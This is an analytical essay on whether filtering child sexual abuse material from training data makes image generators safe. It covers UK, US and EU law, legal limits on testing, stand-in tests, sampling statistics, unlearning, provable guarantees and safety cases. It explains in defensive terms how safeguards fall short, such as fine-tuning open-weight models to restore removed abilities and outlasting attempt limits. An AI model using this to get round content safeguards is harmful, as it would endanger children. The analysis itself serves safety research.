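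Vicky Lankester, a lawyer quoted in the article, sees no meaningful legal difference between a photograph of a real child, a generated image based on one and a realistic image of a child who never existed. But she thinks the law should distinguish between them, because nobody can harm an invented child. The courts have not yet directly addressed a case involving a wholly invented child. In 2024, a court sentenced Hugh Nelson to 18 years in prison for offences involving AI-generated material, but he had used the faces of real children.

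Another lawyer, Daniel Jackson, points out that generated pictures range from obviously artificial to fully photorealistic, so it may be unclear whether the 1978 Act or the 2009 Act applies. Neither Act's definition depends on how a model learned to make the picture.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 adds offences concerning the tools used to make this material. Section 72 deals with "child sexual abuse image-generators", which Mondaq describes as AI tools specifically designed or adapted to produce CSAM. A model fine-tuned for this purpose fits that description much better than the general-purpose model it came from. Jackson expects the line to be hard to draw, because many models can produce both lawful and illegal images.

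The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but only some of it is in force, according to *Crime and Policing Act*, a guide for police forces by the law firm DWF. On 25 August 2026, the official online text, *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Part 5* (2026), still marked section 72 as "prospective", meaning not yet in force.

### Invented children in US law

American law treats invented children differently, because the First Amendment protects speech and the Supreme Court has accepted only certain reasons for restricting it, including obscenity and the protection of real children. Roughly, a work is obscene if an average person, applying community standards, would find that it appeals to an unhealthy interest in sex, and if it shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and has no serious value. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Court let states ban the sale of CSAM even if it wasn't obscene,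 because people abuse children to make it and the pictures are a lasting record of that abuse.

In 1996, Congress extended the federal definition to any picture that "is, or appears to be" of a minor, including computer-generated ones. The Supreme Court struck down this extension in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), because making a wholly computer-generated picture does not involve abusing a child. It also rejected the government's other arguments:

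- Offenders might use the pictures to groom children.
- The pictures might encourage people to commit abuse.
- A ban would shrink the market for real CSAM.
- Prosecutors would struggle to tell generated pictures from photographs.

Congress responded in 2003 with a narrower law. Section 1466A of Title 18 prohibits obscene depictions of minors, including computer-generated ones, even if the minor does not exist. The separate federal definition of "child pornography" now covers wholly computer-generated pictures only if an ordinary viewer would think they show a real minor.

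The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit applied these precedents to a case involving a diffusion model on 25 August 2026. According to the opinion, published by law.co as *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), prosecutors allege that Anderegg used Stable Diffusion with added software components to make obscene images of minors, and sent such images to a child. They charged him with producing, distributing and possessing the images, and with transferring them to a minor.

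The court held that the ban on possession in section 1466A is unconstitutional as applied to Anderegg's possession of these images in his home. It relied on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court ruled that a state can't punish someone merely for having obscene material at home. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Supreme Court made an exception for CSAM showing real children, but the government conceded that Anderegg's images neither showed a real child nor could be linked to one. The government's reasons for extending the exception to invented children were the same ones the Supreme Court had rejected in 2002.

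The ruling covers only private possession at home of images that show no real child, and the charges of production, distribution and transfer remain. Two of the three judges said they would welcome guidance from the Supreme Court because generated images have become much more realistic since 2002. Gullon-Scott (2026) argues in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* that the constitutional rules behind the decision have no real counterpart in Britain.

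Because of the government's concession, the court didn't have to decide whether training a model on pictures of real children connects its outputs to those children. If a later court accepted that connection, the contents of a training set could affect how American law treats a picture. The charges against Anderegg depended on what the images showed and what he allegedly did with them.

### The EU's rule for AI systems

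The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, regulates the companies that supply AI systems as well as the people who use them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds a prohibition on AI systems that generate or manipulate CSAM, in Article 5(1)(bb), which applies from 2 December 2026. A provider may not put such a system on the market or into service in either of two situations:

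1. Producing this material is the system's intended purpose.
2. Producing it is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse.

The ban applies to users only if they use a system in order to produce the material. It doesn't cover accidental outputs or lawful uses of a poorly protected system. INHOPE, an international network of reporting hotlines, emphasises in its explainer *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) that this is not a blanket ban on image generators.

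The second situation is the important one for a general-purpose model with a clean training set. The article lists a system's training among the things that can make an outcome foreseeable, so evidence about the data is relevant. The regulation's recitals (introductory notes) also list data cleaning, training a model to refuse requests, and checking its outputs as possible safeguards. But under the recitals, safeguards are adequate only if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the prohibited output. A developer can't meet that standard just by showing that a training set was target-clean, because the standard concerns what the system produces.

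Some of the wording is unclear. Neither the article nor the recital explaining it gives a success rate at which an outcome becomes "reproducible". A model that produces the outcome once in five attempts would presumably qualify, but one that does so once in a million might not. Neither specifies whether fine-tuning counts as a significant technical modification, which matters most for open-weight models. The recital allows for differences in how companies release their systems. A company can fix a hosted service for every user at once, but it can't change copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

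The EU's AI Office will be able to order companies to give access to the systems it supervises and to keep the documents needed to check their compliance. This could help investigators obtain the kind of training data and testing records that outsiders lacked for early versions of Stable Diffusion.

The EU is also revising its criminal law. INHOPE reports that negotiators reached a provisional agreement in June 2026 on rules covering AI-generated CSAM and systems specifically designed or adapted to produce it. The agreement still needed formal adoption, after which member states would have to write it into national law.

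### Why a direct test can be a crime

A developer can check a training set for known CSAM without anyone opening an image, but directly testing the finished model may create illegal images. According to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), the British government acknowledged in the House of Lords on 27 November 2025 that testers could be prosecuted for images they create. Automating the test wouldn't avoid this problem, because the software would still create the images even if nobody looked at them.

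Data-based safety arguments are attractive because a developer can lawfully gather evidence about a model's training data but has only indirect ways to find out what the model can produce. Inspecting the data still doesn't replace testing the model, even when testing is difficult to arrange.

The UK government plans to let ministers authorise AI developers and charities such as the IWF to test models directly, according to its announcement *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025). The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that these testers could check a model before its release, though some campaigners wanted the government to do more. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) shows that the proposed defence also covers tests for extreme pornography and intimate images made without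 consent.

Authorised testers could leak the images or be harmed by viewing them. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) reports that the government intends to bring together experts in AI and child safety to oversee data security, prevent leaks and support the researchers' wellbeing.

The 2026 Act does not itself authorise any developer or charity to run these tests. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes the testing defence as a delegated power, so a minister must make regulations before anyone can use it. The factsheet also lists defences for Ofcom, the communications regulator, and the intelligence agencies, but these apply to the offence concerning image-generators. A developer who generates CSAM to test a model can't rely on the new defence until regulations that cover that developer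 are in force.

In the EU, the new prohibition doesn't apply where national law provides a "without right" defence, which covers people with a legitimate reason for what they do. The recitals give the example of testing whether a system complies with the prohibition. But they also state that the new rules don't prevent prosecution under other laws. Because the defence has to exist in national law, a company with testers in several member states would have to check the law in each.

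The *Anderegg* decision gives American testers little protection. It leaves the production charge in place, and it depends on the privacy of the home, so it would do little for a company testing a model in its offices. Under the 2002 ruling, a non-obscene picture of an invented child can be protected speech, but a tester can't know before generating a picture whether it will be obscene or resemble a real child. To make direct testing legally safe for American developers, a law would therefore have to cover producing the pictures as well as storing them or showing them to colleagues.

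### What a stand-in has to share with the real concept

Researchers without legal authority to test for CSAM have to use a stand-in concept. The test is informative only if a model's success with the stand-in predicts its success with the prohibited content. Checking this directly would require the prohibited images, so researchers have to argue from how similar the stand-in combination is to the prohibited one.

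Suppose blue triangles were illegal and a developer had removed them from a training set of coloured shapes. If yellow squares were also missing, they would be a good stand-in, because they too pair a familiar colour with a familiar shape. Three triangles would be a poor stand-in, because they combine shape with number instead. In the earlier experiments, models reliably drew unseen pairs of colour and shape but usually failed to combine shape and number, so a tester who relied on three triangles could wrongly conclude that the model could not combine concepts.

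A child wearing glasses is a good stand-in in one respect, because it includes the component that Creţu and colleagues tried to filter out. A filter that removed every image of a child would remove both the stand-in and the prohibited content. In both cases, the other component stays in the training data, because the filter doesn't target glasses or sexual images of adults.

Glasses are also an imperfect proxy because ordinary photo collections contain many children wearing them, whereas CSAM should be absent or very rare. A model that draws a child wearing glasses may therefore be reproducing a combination it saw in training, even if the collection was filtered, because filters can miss examples. The test could then overstate the model's ability to produce combinations it never saw.

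Glasses may also be easier because they cover a small part of the picture and leave most of the face unchanged. Creţu and colleagues counted sunglasses, goggles and monocles as glasses, which gave the models more ways to succeed. The prohibited content may affect much more of the picture or involve more than one person, and the models in earlier experiments were less reliable with more complicated scenes.

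But a child wearing glasses could also be harder to draw. A model can easily leave out or misplace a small object, and captions often don't mention glasses, so the model may learn only a weak link between the word and the object. Glasses can also make a child look older, so a viewer may not count the picture as a success. And if a training set contains many sexual images of adults, the model may have learned that component better than glasses.

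These differences work in opposite directions, and nobody has measured their sizes. A developer therefore can't infer how many attempts a filtered model would need to generate CSAM from the finding that it needs at most 12 for a child wearing glasses. The number could be lower or far higher.

A stand-in is more useful for comparing two models, as the glasses experiment did with filtered and unfiltered models. The success rates may be different for another combination that requires a child, but the filter may reduce them by a similar proportion. This is still an assumption, though a weaker one than assuming that the rates are equal.

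Testing several stand-ins would make the assumption easier to judge. Researchers could choose 20 harmless combinations, remove each from the training data, and see how well a model's success with one predicts its success with the others. If the success rates were similar, a new combination of the same kind would probably have a similar rate. If they ranged from 5% to 95%, the result for glasses alone would be of little use in predicting the result for another combination.

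Authorised testers could go further by testing the same model on both CSAM and harmless stand-ins. They could destroy the illegal images and publish only the success rates, which would show other researchers which harmless tests best predict whether a model can produce CSAM. The UK scheme could allow this, depending on what the regulations permit and whether its overseers thought the benefit justified producing the material.

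### Who decides that a test has succeeded

A test needs a rule for deciding which pictures count as successes. Creţu and colleagues use a function, L, that assigns labels to a picture, such as "child" and "wearing glasses". An attempt succeeds if the labels match the ones the user wanted. Researchers can add labels for image quality, realism, apparent age or resemblance to a particular person.

Each extra requirement in a test's definition of success lowers the success rate and makes the model look safer. Suppose a model draws a blue triangle in half of its attempts, but only one in ten of those triangles has perfectly straight sides. A tester who counts any recognisable blue triangle would report a success rate of 50%, while one who also requires straight sides would report 5%. If blue triangles were illegal however badly drawn, only the 50% figure would reflect the legal risk.

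The laws raise the same issue. A British tester who counted only photorealistic pictures would miss those covered by the 2009 Act. American courts may have to apply community standards of obscenity, which vary from place to place. Age is also hard to judge because an invented person has no date of birth, so a viewer can go only by appearance and any other clues in the picture.

In the glasses experiment, a rating of 1 or more on a scale from −3 to 3 counted as a success, but a different threshold can change the results a great deal. Suppose five people score a picture 2, 1, 1, 0 and −1, and the scores for other pictures follow the same pattern. With a threshold of 1, 60% of the ratings are successes, and by the researchers' formula a user would need four attempts for a 95% chance of a successful picture. With a threshold of 2, only 20% are successes, and the user would need 14 attempts. Publishing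 all the scores would let readers see how much a conclusion depends on the threshold.

Human raters work well for harmless stand-ins, but a direct test for CSAM would expose them to illegal images. An automated classifier could reduce the number they had to see, but its mistakes would affect the result, as those of the child detectors did in the filtering study.

The tester also has to decide whether to test the model alone or the whole service. A hosted service may refuse a request or block the finished picture, so a failed attempt may not show what the model itself can generate. The EU rule applies to AI systems and takes their safeguards into account, so a test of the whole service is relevant to compliance. For an open-weight release, testing the model alone matters more, because users can run it without the company's filters.

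### Why no set of failed requests proves inability

A developer can't test every possible request to prove that a model is unable to generate harmful images, because there are too many. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ ten-word requests, and a computer that tried a billion every second would need about 30 trillion years to try them all.

Testers therefore try a sample and use statistics to set an upper limit on the success rate. If every attempt fails, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, any success rate that would have given less than a 5% chance of so many failures in a row. After 10,000 straight failures, the upper limit is about 0.03%, or three successes in 10,000 attempts.

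At a rate of 0.03%, a user needs about 10,000 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. This equals the number of failures in the test because both calculations use the probability that every attempt fails. A test with n failures and no successes therefore can't rule out that a user would probably succeed within about n attempts.

Meeting a demanding standard this way takes a very large test. To show that a model would resist a user for 20 years, as in the earlier example, a tester would need about 126 million attempts without a single success. A thousand computers could generate the pictures in a little over a week, but someone would then have to judge them. If an automated checker wrongly flagged one harmless picture in a thousand, people would have to review 126,000 false alarms.

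Even a test of that size would apply only to the kinds of request it included. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to describe a blue triangle, and a model always succeeds with one of them and always fails with the rest. A tester who makes 100 attempts, each with a randomly chosen description, has about a 90% chance of never using the one that works. A user who knows that description will succeed on the first attempt. Testers can search for unusual wordings instead of choosing at random, but they can't know that they have found every wording that works. A model may also have abilities that ordinary requests don't trigger, as in the experiments with coloured shapes.

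Open-weight models add another set of possibilities, because users can change the model before making a request. Creţu and colleagues include this in their standard:

time to adapt the model + time per picture × attempts needed ≥ chosen period

For a user who doesn't adapt the model, the first term is zero, so safety depends on the number of attempts. For an open-weight model, they argue that adaptation should take about as much effort as training a new model from scratch. A developer could measure that effort for known adaptation methods but not for ones nobody has invented yet.

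Testing can't establish that an AI system is "incapable of producing" CSAM, although PublicTechnology reports that the British government hopes testing will ensure this. Testing can find faults for a developer to correct, and it can support a more limited claim, such as that a given version of a model produced no prohibited pictures in a million attempts with specified kinds of request. Such a result could help a provider meet the EU standard, which requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the likelihood of prohibited outputs.

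## How far an argument from clean data can go

Testing can't prove that a model is unable to produce something, so developers and researchers still look to training data for reassurance. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), a paper on the harm such material does, argues that "in principle" a mainstream diffusion model should not produce CSAM on request if its developer followed best practice in cleaning the data. It adds that some developers still don't filter out CSAM, and that many older models trained without filtering remain easy to obtain. Whether the principle is right depends on the two premises of the data-based safety argument, that the training set contained no prohibited content and that a model produces only what it was trained on.

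### What a clean sample shows

Suppose a developer has two billion training images. Reviewers with the necessary legal authority check 3,000 of them, chosen at random, and find nothing prohibited. If a share q of the collection were prohibited, the chance of finding none in the sample would be

(1 − q)³⁰⁰⁰

This falls to 5% when q is about 0.001. The reviewers can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 0.1% of the collection is prohibited. But 0.1% of two billion is two million images. Larger samples lower the limit in proportion:

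| Images checked, none prohibited | Upper limit on the prohibited share | Images that could remain in two billion |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2,000,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 20,000 |
| 30,000,000 | 0.00001% | 200 |

To be 95% confident that the collection contains no prohibited images, the reviewers would have to check 95% of it, or 1.9 billion images.

Random samples are also a poor way to find rare things. LAION-5B contained at least 1,008 confirmed cases of CSAM, but a random sample of 3,000 of its 5.85 billion entries would have had about one chance in 1,900 of including any of them. The Stanford researchers found them by searching where such images were most likely to be. A targeted search can prove that a collection isn't clean, but it gives no upper limit on how much remains in the parts nobody searched.

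The limit from a random sample covers only what the reviewers can recognise. If they overlook 6% of prohibited images at random, the limit rises only from 0.1% to about 0.106%. But a larger sample won't reveal a kind of image they never recognise.

Audits work much better for components, which are far more common. After Creţu and colleagues filtered CC3M, about 0.6% of the images still showed children, so a random sample of 3,000 would contain about 18. Ordinary reviewers could lawfully look for these images, and at five seconds an image the check would take about four hours. A false claim to have removed all images of children from a collection is therefore much easier to expose than a false claim to have removed all CSAM.

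### What the evidence has refuted

Experiments have shown that image models can do more than copy whole training images. Models have drawn many combinations of colour and shape that were missing from their training sets, and one drew a cow jumping over a candlestick without having seen an example.

The experiments haven't refuted the narrower claim that a model can't draw a combination if it never learned one of the parts. A model that never saw anything blue didn't learn to change an object's colour, and generators trained only on dogs and related animals almost never drew the other classes. The claim is less certain for properties that vary by degree, such as size or age, because a model may be able to go slightly beyond the range in its training images.

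Some apparent counterexamples to the narrower claim are failures to clean the data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which let other people reuse them. The collection contained no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but the model could still draw a figure that a court might consider substantially similar to him. It had learned what he looks like from people's own photographs, including some taken at Disney World. Filtering by licence hadn't removed Mickey from the training data, so this example doesn't show that a model can draw a character it has never seen.

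Bogen and colleagues use Spider-Man to show how hard it is to decide what to remove. A developer could delete every official picture of him and still leave photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes at Halloween. Deleting everything that might help a model draw him would mean removing comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human figure. That might work, but the model would also lose the ability to draw many other things.

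### Removing data and suppressing outputs

Machine unlearning research tries to remove the effects of particular training data from a model. Bogen and colleagues argue that the term now covers two goals. *Removal* means that certain data has no influence on the model, and the surest way to do this is to delete the data and train a new model from scratch. *Suppression* means making certain outputs less likely, for example by training the model further or checking its pictures before users see them.

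Removing abuse images from training data and preventing a model from generating them are separate goals, and neither can replace the other. If a survivor wants a company to stop using images of her abuse, blocking certain outputs isn't enough, because her images would still have shaped the model. But if the company removes her images and retrains, the new model may still produce similar pictures from what it learned from the rest of its training data. Bogen and colleagues therefore write that removing CSAM from training data may be necessary but is not sufficient.

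Researchers often call retraining from scratch the "gold standard" of unlearning. Creţu and colleagues cite Bogen and colleagues for the view that filtering is the gold standard for disabling unwanted abilities. But Bogen and colleagues put the phrase in quotation marks as a warning, because retraining removes particular examples but not necessarily the patterns they share with other examples.

Other researchers are more positive about filtering. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering made their language models more than ten times as resistant to tampering as the best safeguards added after training did. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), a study of sexual deepfakes, describes removing sexual images from training data as a key defence against intimate images made without consent.

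These views are compatible with the warning from Bogen and colleagues, because filtering could be the strongest safeguard available for an open-weight model and still not guarantee anything about its outputs. O'Brien and colleagues claim only that it can be "a useful component" of managing the risk. Their evidence comes from models that lacked specific facts, which are hard to infer, whereas an image generator may only have to combine things it has learned. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse*, researchers don't yet fully understand how filtering affects diffusion models' resistance to harmful fine-tuning.

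Cleaning the data has benefits even without a guarantee that the model can't generate harmful images. A model is extremely unlikely to reproduce a detailed photograph that was never in its training set, so removing an image of abuse almost eliminates the risk that the model will copy it. Removal also stops the company from using a record of someone's abuse to build a product. This would be a good reason to remove CSAM even if removal had no effect on what the model could generate.

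Cleaning the training data may also prevent accidents. Suppose it lowers the chance of a prohibited picture from one in 1,000 attempts to one in 10,000. A determined user can compensate by making ten times as many attempts, but people who never wanted such a picture will get 90% fewer of them. The difficulty measure in the glasses experiment doesn't capture this benefit, because it counted the attempts a persistent user would need.

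### Four versions of the argument

A developer can rely on clean data in several ways, which need different assumptions and sacrifice different amounts of lawful content:

| What the developer relies on | What has to be true | Lawful pictures lost |
|---|---|---|
| Target-clean data | The model can't combine the components it has learned | Almost none |
| Component-clean data | The model can't learn the missing component from the remaining images | Pictures of children, or sexual images of adults |
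| No people in the data | The model can't learn the human form from anything else | All pictures of people |
| Clean data with testing and controls | The tests reflect how people will use the system, and the controls stay in place | Whatever the cleaning removes, plus harmless requests refused by mistake |

**Target-clean data.** The experiments with shapes contradict the assumption behind this version of the argument. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a review of the first year of industry commitments on child safety, concludes that removing CSAM from training data "isn't enough". It also warns that general filters for adult content can miss CSAM, so developers need specialised tools and expert review. Developers still have little reason to skip this cleaning, since it removes almost nothing lawful. They can add other safeguards to a closed-weight model later, but not to copies of an open-weight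 model that people have already downloaded.

**Component-clean data.** This version of the argument has better support, because models have usually failed when a component was really missing. But removing a component completely is difficult. Creţu and colleagues couldn't find all the children in their image collections, and they report that later studies still got sexually explicit images from Stable Diffusion 2 models, whose developer had filtered out sexual images. They suggest studying which pictures of children teach a model to draw them. If distant figures in the background don't matter, a detector could miss them without much harm.

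Removing all images of children from the training data would make a model less useful for illustrating a children's book or a leaflet about vaccination. Removing sexual images instead would preserve those uses but could exclude lawful art and medical pictures, because it is hard to define where sexual content begins. Filtering can also have side effects that are hard to predict. Creţu and colleagues noticed that their filtered models seemed to draw more mothers with head coverings, although they didn't measure this.

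The guide by Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommends this version cautiously, asking developers of open-source models only for "best efforts" to separate children from adult sexual content. For models designed to make people look younger, it drops this qualification and tells developers to leave out adult sexual content altogether, presumably because such a model has to learn what young people look like. The guide says separation should have a significant effect, but claims only that it makes misuse harder. It also warns that too much cleaning can reduce a model's other abilities, and that automated detectors may work better on children with light skin than on those with dark skin.

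The guide recommends separation only for open models. It recommends checking requests and outputs only for closed models, whose developers can see both. Users can train an open-weight model further on whatever its developer left out, so the guide recommends separation where its effect is easiest to reverse. However, the training data is also one of the few things the developer of an open model controls.

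Thorn (2024) announced that nine companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI, had committed to the guide's principles, and a fuller list from Thorn adds Amazon and Invoke. The wording allows companies to apply the principles differently. Meta (2024) committed to the principles "to be applied as appropriate", while Stability AI specifically promised separation in its datasets for images, video and audio, as well as annual transparency reports from 2025.

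These pledges don't show what any particular model was trained on. In its review of the first year, Thorn reports that leading AI companies filtered multiple training datasets for CSAM and other abusive material and blocked hundreds of thousands of attempts to generate harmful content. But the companies supplied this information, and Thorn didn't verify it. Thorn also found that more companies needed a strategy for harmful combinations.

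**No people.** The main evidence for this version is OpenAI's filtered GLIDE model, which never drew a recognisable human on its own. Losing the ability to draw people would hardly matter for a tool that designs wallpaper or furniture, but it would prevent a general image generator from making portraits, crowds, sports scenes and most advertising.

Bogen and colleagues relate this trade-off to an older hope for a computer that can do everything except one forbidden thing. A toaster is safe in many respects because it can do so little, but the abilities that make a computer useful also make it hard to restrict. A hosted image generator with no people in its training data would be closer to the toaster. An open-weight one would start with the same limits, but users could try to teach it to draw people, and the GLIDE study didn't measure how much training that would take.

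A safety argument that combines clean data with testing and controls can hold even if the model is able to produce the prohibited content, because it relies on those other safeguards to catch what the cleaning fails to prevent.

Thorn's guide suggests a partial test that developers may be able to run lawfully. They can check separately whether a model can generate adult sexual content and whether it can generate children. If it does both well and is generally good at combining concepts, the risk that it can produce CSAM may be high. Similarly, a developer could estimate whether a model can draw a blue triangle by checking whether it can draw blue things and triangles, and how well it combines other colours and shapes. If the model fails on either component, that is useful evidence the cleaning worked. If it succeeds on both, the test doesn't show how often the prohibited combination would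 appear, because success rates vary widely between combinations.

A hosted service can also check finished pictures. Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter for Spider-Man has to recognise Spider-Man, so a company may have to put back into the system what it removed from the model. To block a combination, the company could use separate detectors for the components. For example, a filter could block blue triangles by combining a colour detector with a shape detector, without being trained on a blue triangle.

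How much clean data adds to these controls depends on how they work. Suppose blue triangles are prohibited, a hosted model draws them in 25% of attempts, and an automatic check blocks 99% of those images, so one attempt in 400 gets a blue triangle through. If the company allows each user 100 attempts, a user who spends them all trying to get a blue triangle has about a 22% chance of succeeding. If cleaner data lowers the model's rate from 25% to 2.5%, that chance falls to about 2.5%.

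Suppose the company doesn't limit attempts but closes an account after ten blocked pictures. With either model, the user has about a 10% chance of getting a blue triangle before the account closes. The cleaner model produces blue triangles less often, but the user gets more attempts before reaching ten blocked pictures. These figures assume that the check's mistakes are independent and that each user has one account, so a real service might do worse.

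Closed weights don't help much if the controls are weak. *Video Deepfake Abuse* reports that in late December 2025, users widely misused the image-editing feature of Grok, xAI's closed-weight system, to make intimate images of people without their consent. Grok produced up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour.

Open-weight models can't include this kind of control. According to Bogen and colleagues, anyone who builds a service on an open-weight model has to add the checks themselves. *Video Deepfake Abuse* finds that adapted versions of open-weight models contribute more to misuse than the originals do. Thorn asks companies to clean the data for open-weight models as they do for closed ones, document their tests for misuse, and invest in research on safeguards that still work after a model is changed.

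### What a mathematical guarantee can cover

Researchers have proved guarantees about how much a particular piece of training data can affect a model's outputs. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, wanted to limit the risk that a model copies a copyrighted work from its training set. For each work C, they compare the real model with a "safe" model trained without access to C. In the strictest version of their definition, a model p is *k-near access-free* if, for every request x and every possible output y,

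p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ · safe_C(y | x)

So training on C can make any output at most 2ᵏ times as probable as it would be without C. Adding up the probabilities of all outputs that count as copies of C gives the same limit for copying:

p(copy of C | x) ≤ 2ᵏ · safe_C(copy of C | x)

Suppose k is 10, so 2ᵏ is 1,024, and the safe model has one chance in a trillion of reproducing a certain photograph by accident. The real model then has at most about one chance in a billion. The limit is useful because a detailed photograph is so unlikely to appear by accident.

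Vyas and colleagues also show how to build such a model. A developer splits the training set in two, with each copyrighted work in only one half, and trains a model on each half. The developer then combines the models to suppress outputs that only one of them is likely to produce. Only one model is likely to copy a given photograph, so the combined model is unlikely to do so. If both halves contain blue things and triangles, both models may be able to draw a blue triangle, so the combined model could still produce one.

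The inequality shows the same limitation. It holds for any kind of output, so a developer can replace "copy of C" with "blue triangle". But a model trained without blue triangles may still draw them 95% of the time. With k at 10, the limit is 1,024 × 95%, which is above 100% and rules nothing out. Even with k at 0, which would make the real model identical to the safe one, the limit would be 95%. The guarantee compares a model with one trained on cleaner data, but it doesn't show that the second model is harmless, which a data-based safety argument has to establish.

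The guarantee can also fail to prevent copying. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that a near access-free model can still let users reproduce training data exactly. The definition limits each request separately, so small amounts of information can add up over many requests. Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still give useful protection in practice, but proposes a different guarantee. It covers users who would be unlikely to copy a work if the training data had contained neither the work nor anything derived from it.

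Both guarantees suit copyright because copyright law allows independent creation. If two poets write the same poem without knowing of each other's work, neither has copied. CSAM laws have no equivalent rule.

### Writing a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) note in *Safety Cases* that six UK industries use this method, and they adapt it to AI systems that might cause a catastrophe. A developer could use the same structure for other harms, including those from image generators.

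An *inability argument* is that a system couldn't cause the harm in any realistic setting, even without restrictions. A *control argument* is that specific measures prevent harm the system might be able to cause without them. The argument that a model can't generate harmful images because its training data contained none is an inability argument.

Clymer and colleagues require much more evidence to show that a system is unable to cause harm. Testers first work out how someone might use an unrestricted system to cause harm. They then design substitute tasks that any system capable of that harm could also do. The developer must show that the system fails these tasks even after fine-tuning intended to help it succeed, and that this fine-tuning reliably brings out abilities the system has. The system must also remain incapable while it is in use, and the testers must be about as good at finding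 harmful uses as real users are.

The models that Creţu and colleagues trained wouldn't meet this standard. The substitute task was to draw a child wearing glasses, and the filtered models succeeded within 12 attempts, even without fine-tuning. In the test of perfect filtering, a model that couldn't draw the missing cartoon character learned to after fine-tuning. An inability argument therefore doesn't seem feasible for a general image generator, although it might work for a narrow one that has never learned to draw people.

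*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an inability argument that breaks the general claim into specific dangerous abilities and gives evidence that the system lacks each one. The paper doesn't claim that such a case would be sufficient even for current systems. For an image generator, the abilities might include drawing each component of a harmful image and combining the components. Listing these separately would show exactly where the argument was weak.

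The argument also depends on what counts as inability. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) puts a system that can't cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used" in the same category as a model trained to refuse certain requests. A model that refuses to draw a blue triangle may still be able to draw one. Clymer and colleagues treat reliable good behaviour as the basis for a separate kind of argument, called trustworthiness, which seems clearer.

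A company with a hosted service could instead combine evidence about its data with a control argument. With invented figures, its claim might read:

> We compared all two billion training images with lists of known CSAM, searched the rest with a specialised classifier, and removed and reported what we found. We then filtered out images of children. Reviewers checked a random sample of 30,000 remaining images and found no children, so we are 95% confident that no more than about 200,000 images of children remained. We do not have this information for the ready-made text encoder. The law does not allow us to test for CSAM directly, so we tested 20 harmless combinations that include a child. In one million attempts, the model succeeded 2% of the time, compared with 60% for a matching model trained without the filter. When we set the service's checks to block these combinations, about one attempt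 in 50,000 succeeded. These results apply only to version 3 of our service and the kinds of request we tested, and they do not show that the model is unable to produce CSAM. We will repeat the tests whenever we change the model or the checks.

Others can examine and dispute a claim like this. From the success rate, they can calculate that a user would need about 150,000 attempts for a 95% chance of success, then ask whether the company's limits on accounts would stop the user before that point. They can also ask whether the 20 combinations are similar enough to the prohibited one, and whether some succeeded far more often than average. Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators also review a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. They also recommend that auditors withdraw approval if new evidence undermines the safety case.

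The developer of an open-weight model would have to leave out the result for the service's checks, because users can run the model without them. The developer could instead estimate how much data, time and money someone would need to restore the missing ability through further training. That estimate would be low for the image models researchers have tested so far.
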